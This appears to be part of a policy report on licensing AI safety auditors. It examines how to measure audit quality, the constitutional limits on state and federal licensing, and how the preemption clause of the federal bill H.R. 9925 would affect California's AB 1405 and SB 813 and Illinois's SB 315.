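Common rules for how audits are done may help evaluators work across state lines as much as common rules for licences. *The Effect of Regulatory Harmonization on Cross-border Labor Migration* (Bloomfield, Brüggemann and colleagues, 2015) found that more accountants moved between countries after the European Union brought its members' accounting and auditing standards closer together. If American states agreed on how to audit a developer's safety framework, evaluators would have less to learn in each new state, even if they still needed separate licences.

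### Too few evaluators for the same methods

The adviser study could detect a change affecting about 20 people a year because it followed almost 90,000 people. Nobody will be able to run a study that large on frontier AI assessments. Suppose 20 per cent of assessments contained a serious mistake under state licences and 10 per cent did under a federal licence. Researchers would need about 200 assessments under each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical test. At a dozen assessments a year nationwide, collecting those 400 would take more than 30 years.

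The number of disasters is an even less useful measure. If 30 licensed assessments led to no disasters, the true risk could still be almost 10 per cent per assessment. Officials would be wrong to treat a few years without a disaster as proof that their licence worked.

Mostly the same organisations would apply for licences under either system. Comparing METR under a California licence with METR under a federal one would mostly measure differences in supervision, since its staff and methods would be the same. The banking study compared supervisors in a similar way, but it used thousands of examinations.

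A regulator of only seven evaluators has the advantage that it can read the files behind every report, which bank and securities regulators cannot do for every firm they supervise. It could learn more by studying each missed danger closely than from an average. It could also get more data from test exercises with planted faults. Twelve exercises with 20 faults each would give 240 tests of whether evaluators find faults, though the results would not be fully independent because an evaluator that misses one fault is likely to miss similar ones.

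### What to measure in California

California's scheme could start to fill these gaps if its Government Operations Agency decides what to record before the scheme begins. Charoenwong and colleagues could judge the effect of the advisers' move only because they had records of complaints from the three years before it. California's register becomes compulsory in January 2029, so the agency would need figures for at least 2027 and 2028, which it could request from auditors when they register.

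| What to record | What it would help to show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time and cost of each application, with refusals and withdrawals | Whether the scheme keeps good evaluators out | Weak applicants may withdraw before a refusal, and strong ones may never apply |
| The agency's expert staff, salaries and budget | Whether a shortage of resources weakens supervision | One agency's figures mean little until other states record the same things |
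| Complaints, who made them and what the agency did | Whether the agency follows up | Developers may complain about strict auditors |
| Serious problems found in each audit | Whether some auditors are unusually lenient | Careful developers have fewer problems to find |
| Evidence or access that developers refused | Whether a poor audit was the auditor's fault | Auditors may stop asking for what they expect a developer to refuse |
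| Developers that change auditors after a critical report | Whether developers look for lenient auditors | A developer may have changed because of price or delays |
| Time and money spent on approvals in other states | How much reciprocity would save | The figure will be close to zero until other states require approval |

The agency will not automatically receive most of this, because under AB 1405 audit reports go to the client. But auditors must keep their documentation, and the legislature could give the agency a right to collect it in confidence. For IVOs, the agency may not need to wait for the legislature, because it could probably use the application requirements it must develop by 2028 to ask for much of the information.

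The agency will be able to make some comparisons without new rules. California lets licensed accountants follow their own profession's standards, so the agency could compare their audits with those of other registered auditors. Because accountants may attract simpler work, it should compare only audits of similar systems. For frontier developers, it could also use the redacted audits that Illinois law will make public from 2028.

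A blind repeat of a few assessments each year would be the most informative measurement. The agency should choose them by lottery, because picking the ones that look risky, as federal inspectors of company auditors often do, makes it hard to tell how common bad work is. California could also use the lottery to decide whether its own staff or federal evaluators led each review, which would reproduce the rotation used in bank supervision on a small scale. With a dozen assessments a year, repeating three would add about a quarter to the total cost.

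## What the Constitution and federal preemption allow

The Constitution permits state licences for AI auditors, a federal licence, and most combinations of the two. A state may not use its licence to shield local auditors from out-of-state competition, and Congress may not order states to run a licensing scheme. The effect of H.R. 9925 on existing state laws is less certain. The bill would limit what states may require of AI developers, and lawyers could read its wording as either ending Illinois's audit duty or leaving it in place.

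### What a state may require of outsiders

States have broad power to protect their residents' health and safety, and courts have long accepted occupational licensing as a use of that power. Illinois could therefore require a licence for anyone who audits compliance with an Illinois law, even if the auditor works in Ohio and the developer is in California.

The main limit on state licensing comes from the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade among the states. Courts read it as also restraining states when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. They nearly always strike down state laws that openly favour locals. In 2019 the Supreme Court struck down Tennessee's rule that applicants for a liquor-shop licence must have lived in the state for two years. A law reserving AI audits for firms with a California office would face the same objection.

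Even a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is invalid if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefit. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at its existing plant in California, so that buyers would know where the melons came from. The Court ruled for the grower, which would have had to build a new plant for about $200,000 to comply.

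*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California bans the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding sows in very small pens, and nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. Producers complained that the ban in effect regulated farms elsewhere. The Court upheld the ban, although the justices disagreed about how judges should weigh costs to business against benefits such as animal welfare. After *Ross*, a developer that sells its models in Illinois could hardly avoid an Illinois audit just because its offices are in San Francisco.

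A developer would have a better case if many states each required their own audit of the same model. A pork producer can set aside some farms for California, but an AI developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state. After nineteen audits, a twentieth may not protect anyone else. States could weaken this argument by accepting each other's audit reports.

Illinois also faces a narrower complaint. In the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the duty to file a disclosure statement applies to developers that build or operate a model at least partly in Illinois, but the audit duty has no such limit. A court would probably read a similar limit into the audit duty, because a state has little authority over a company with no connection to it.

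### Recognition and compacts

The Constitution does not require California to honour an Illinois licence. The Full Faith and Credit Clause comes closest, since it requires states to respect each other's laws, records and court judgments. The requirement is strictest for judgments, so if an Illinois court ordered an auditor to repay a client, California's courts would have to enforce the order. But courts do not generally make a state replace its own statute with another state's on a matter within its authority. A licence is permission under one state's law, so it has no force in another state unless that state has agreed to recognise it.

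States run a legal risk when they punish other states for refusing to reciprocate. In 1976 the Supreme Court stopped Mississippi from shutting out milk from a Louisiana plant because Louisiana had not signed a reciprocity agreement. However, in 2014 a federal appeals court upheld an Arizona rule that excused lawyers from the bar examination only if their home state did the same for Arizona's lawyers. Lawyers from other states could still take the examination. A state that licenses AI auditors would therefore be safer offering a faster route to those from reciprocating states and letting everyone else apply in the ordinary way.

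The Constitution requires states to get Congress's consent for any compact, but since 1893 the Supreme Court has required it only when a compact could increase the states' power and reduce the federal government's. In 1978 the Court upheld a tax compact that Congress had never approved, partly because members could leave and the compact's commission had no powers that the states lacked individually. The nurses' compact also operates without Congress's consent.

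An interstate compact that only recognised AI auditors' licences would probably not need Congress's consent. It might need consent if its commission ruled on matters such as access to nuclear weapons tests. Consent would be useful even if it were not required, because it generally gives a compact the force of federal law and could protect it from challenges that an ordinary state licence might face.

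### What Congress can do itself

Congress can license people directly when their work affects trade among the states. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), the Supreme Court held that a federal licence for coastal shipping overrode a steamboat monopoly granted by New York. Frontier AI models are sold in every state, so a federal licence for the people who assess them should be constitutional.

States also cannot demand their own licence for work that a federal licence authorises. In 1963 the Court ruled that Florida could not stop a non-lawyer registered with the federal Patent Office from preparing patent applications. On the same reasoning, California could not make a federally licensed IVO pass a state test before doing its federal assessments there.

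Congress has much less power over the states themselves. A 1993 gun law made local police chiefs run background checks on buyers, and in *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Court held that Congress could not conscript state officers in this way. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) it struck down a law forbidding states to authorise sports betting, because Congress may not tell a state legislature which laws to enact or keep. So Congress could not simply direct Illinois to test AI auditors.

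Congress can offer the states a choice, as it did with mortgage licences by providing a federal substitute. It can also attach conditions to grants, although the Court ruled in 2012 that it could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money. According to Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025), senators tried a version of this with the failed ban on state AI laws, which they shortened from ten years to five and tied to new broadband funding before the Senate removed it.

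The preemption clause in H.R. 9925 is worded as a limit on what states may adopt or enforce, which also raises a question under *Murphy*. The clause should survive because it would give developers a right to operate free of certain state rules. In *Murphy*, the Court explained that a similarly worded airline law was valid because in substance it gave airlines the same kind of right.

### Publishing an evaluation without a licence

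An evaluation is partly speech, so the First Amendment limits both state and federal licensing. A law requiring researchers to hold a licence before testing a public chatbot and posting the results would probably be unconstitutional, because that work is close to journalism. A law requiring a licence to sign audits mandated by statute is much less likely to be struck down, since the signature has legal consequences and a client relies on it.

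Courts disagree about the cases in between. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that speech does not lose protection just because a professional is speaking. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that Mississippi had to justify applying its licensing rules for surveyors to a company that drew maps from property records. In 2024 another appeals court upheld North Carolina's licence requirement for a business selling maps made from drone photographs.

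GovBuddy's text of SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts an audit on behalf of a third party. If courts read AB 1405 the same way, its registration rule would not apply to independent researchers. Other states could copy that limit and avoid much of the problem.

### The executive order and the lawsuits

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 on state AI laws directs federal agencies to take steps that could lead to lawsuits, new guidance and conditions on federal money. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that the order does not itself invalidate any state law. Only an act of Congress, a rule that Congress has authorised or a conflict with the Constitution can displace a state law, so a president cannot do it just by declaring a policy.

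The attorney general set up an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 to challenge state laws in court. A Justice Department memo directs the task force to consult White House advisers about which laws to challenge. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March, and that the order named only Colorado's.

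Colorado's law required companies to prevent AI systems from discriminating. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join the case later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the department's move as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department argued that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting efforts to increase diversity.

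Colorado agreed not to enforce its AI Act against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. By July the state had repealed the Act, but Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new administration proposal against state AI laws still singled out the Act.

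In August the department supported xAI in a second case, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) says the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view of a case. The department does not seem to have challenged any law on AI auditors.

The task force's argument in Colorado would be of little use against a state licence for AI auditors, because an audit of whether a model could help make a weapon does not require a developer to treat people of different races differently. The task force would more likely turn to the dormant Commerce Clause, where *Ross* is a serious obstacle. The order may still discourage states from acting, because a small state may not want to spend money defending a licence that only a few firms would hold.

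### The June draft's three-year limit

Congress could settle the matter by statute. The June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could displace the state laws on frontier developers.

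The draft's main federal duties would also have expired after three years, so states would have regained their powers just as federal oversight ended. King reports that more than 200 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the limit. Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the limit for H.R. 9925 but dropped the end date.

### What H.R. 9925 would stop states from doing

Section 9 of the bill, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, forbids states and cities to adopt or enforce any rule that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

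- disclosure of catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them;
- outside audits, evaluations and verification relating to those risks;
- reporting of safety incidents.

The second area includes any rule requiring a developer to obtain a certificate or other approval, or to give assessors access to its models. A state could not avoid the ban by renaming an audit duty.

States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. New York City could therefore keep requiring audits of hiring tools. The purchasing exception might matter more for licences, because a state could refuse to buy models from any developer that had not hired a state-licensed auditor, and large states buy enough software for developers to care.

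The ban is also limited by its use of the term "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines by reference to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A state could argue that it could still require audits of models trained with fewer. According to Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall into that group.

Developers would answer that Congress had chosen the threshold deliberately and that stricter state rules would undermine it. Courts sometimes strike down state laws that obstruct a federal scheme, even if no clause in the federal law mentions them. Courts may also find that federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state ones. Bullock gives the example of nuclear power, where courts held that federal law displaced state rules on building and operating plants but left many other state rules in force. H.R. 9925 lists what it displaces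 and what it preserves, which makes it harder to argue that Congress meant to displace more.

### Whether "new" covers existing laws

Whether Illinois's audit duty stays in force depends on the meaning of "new", which the bill does not define. If it means "adopted after this bill", Illinois keeps its law but other states cannot copy it. King seems to read the clause this way, since he describes it as taking precedence over "new state laws".

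The June draft gives this reading some support. AI CERTs, a certification company, quotes it as barring states from "establishing, continuing, or enforcing" their laws. H.R. 9925 omits "continuing" and adds "new", apparently to spare existing laws. The ban on enforcement would still have a purpose, because a state might pass a new law despite the bill and then try to enforce it.

But "new" could also mean "additional to what federal law requires", whatever the date of the state law. The sponsors appear to have meant this. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which were all enacted before the House received the bill. AVERI's request that state laws stay in force until federal replacements are ready also makes sense only if the bill would displace those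 laws.

A state might then argue that a duty identical to a federal one is not "new" because it adds nothing. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about medical devices in 1996, when it allowed people to sue under state rules that matched federal requirements. Illinois could perhaps keep enforcing the part of its audit duty that overlapped with the federal audit, but only once the federal duty existed.

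The sponsors' summary makes courts somewhat more likely to rule that existing laws are displaced, but judges who give little weight to such documents could easily decide otherwise. Congress could prevent years of litigation by replacing "new" with a date or a list of statutes.

### SB 813

California's SB 813 would almost certainly survive on any of these readings. Its mark for auditors is voluntary, so section 9 gives developers nothing to object to, and the provision that lets a court consider an audit as evidence does not require anyone to have one.

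H.R. 9925 would still make the mark less valuable, because California could not later make developers hire a state-designated IVO to assess catastrophic risks. California could require one for other purposes, such as checking hiring software for bias. The shared name might also cause confusion, because the federal bill requires a federal licence for anyone "seeking to act as an IVO". A developer might argue that this stops California from giving the title to anyone without one. The better reading is that the rule covers only work under the federal bill, because the bill defines an IVO as an organisation licensed under it.

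### AB 1405

AB 1405 would probably survive too, because its duties fall on auditors. Congress has treated a business and its skilled workers separately before. Bullock notes that when Congress barred state rules on airlines' rates, routes and services in 1978, it did not bar state licensing requirements for pilots.

Developers could object that registration restricts them too, because they could hire only registered auditors. This restriction seems too indirect to count as an obligation on developers, particularly when registration requires no test of skill.

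The bill's definition of a developer includes any company that builds or owns an AI model, even for internal use, so it would cover many consultancies and some evaluators. Read literally, section 9 might exempt them from AB 1405 when they audit catastrophic risks, while an auditor that owns no models would have to register. A court would probably avoid this odd result by asking whether the law regulates the company as a developer or as an auditor, but Congress could easily make that distinction explicit.

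AB 1405 could also survive preemption but apply to fewer audits. It covers audits of compliance with California law, and the main California law for frontier developers is SB 53. If H.R. 9925 displaced SB 53, registered auditors would have little state-law work left with frontier developers, although they could still check compliance with privacy or discrimination laws.

### Illinois SB 315

SB 315 is the most exposed of the three to preemption, because it requires developers to hire an auditor and the federal bill lists outside audits as an area closed to states. The best defence of the law is that this duty is not new. But although Illinois enacted the duty in July 2026, audits do not begin until 2028. If Congress passed the federal bill in 2027, developers could argue that the duty was still new because it had not started.

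Other parts of the act might survive. Section 9 does not mention whistleblowers, so Illinois could probably keep its protections for developers' employees, which H.R. 9925 lacks. It could probably also still require developers to disclose who owns them, because ownership is not information about risk.

If the audit duty survived, Illinois could let developers satisfy it by following federal law, but H.R. 9925 might not qualify. The state's test calls for outside audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting, while the bill's annual audit checks only whether a developer has followed its own safety framework.

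### When duties would start and stop

State audit duties could lapse before the federal government had licensed any IVO. H.R. 9925 does not delay the start of section 9, so the section's limits on states would begin on enactment, while the main federal duties would begin a year or more later. The table assumes that section 9 displaces existing state laws and that the first IVO gets its licence a year after enactment.

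| Event | Enactment on 1 July 2027 | Enactment on 1 July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on state law begin | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| Illinois's audit duty | Never starts | Ends after six months |
| Federal licensing rules due | 28 December 2027 | 28 December 2028 |
| Large developers must publish a framework and hire an annual auditor | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2029 |
| First IVO licensed (assumed) | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2029 |
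| Very large developers must hire an IVO | 1 July 2029 | 1 July 2030 |
| First IVO report due | 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2031 |

If the federal law were enacted in July 2027, developers would have no audit duty for the first half of 2028, when Illinois's duty would otherwise have applied. If it were enacted in 2028 or later, the gap would last a full year. The unlicensed federal audit would then close most of that gap, long before any IVO reported.

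However, the first federal audit might not reveal much, because a developer has the same deadline for publishing its safety framework and hiring an auditor to check compliance with it. An auditor hired that day might have no record of compliance to examine. Under Illinois law, by contrast, auditors would also check the transparency reports that developers publish with new models.

Other duties could lapse sooner. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) says most of Illinois's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. If H.R. 9925 displaced those laws, the United States might go up to a year without a law requiring developers to publish frameworks. The federal office would also have 180 days to set up a system for reporting incidents. Developers would probably keep their frameworks in the meantime, but could weaken them without breaking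 the law.

Section 9 would leave a permanent gap in audit coverage, because the federal audit duty has a spending test and Illinois's does not. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model but spent only $800 million on AI over three years would not need a federal audit, and Illinois could not require one.

Bullock argues that Congress should displace state law only to the extent that it replaces that law with federal policy. H.R. 9925 comes fairly close to this standard on subject matter, but much less so on timing and on which companies it covers. Congress could fix both problems by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty applies to the same developer. Developers might have to prepare for two sets of rules during the transition, but they would already be preparing for Illinois's.
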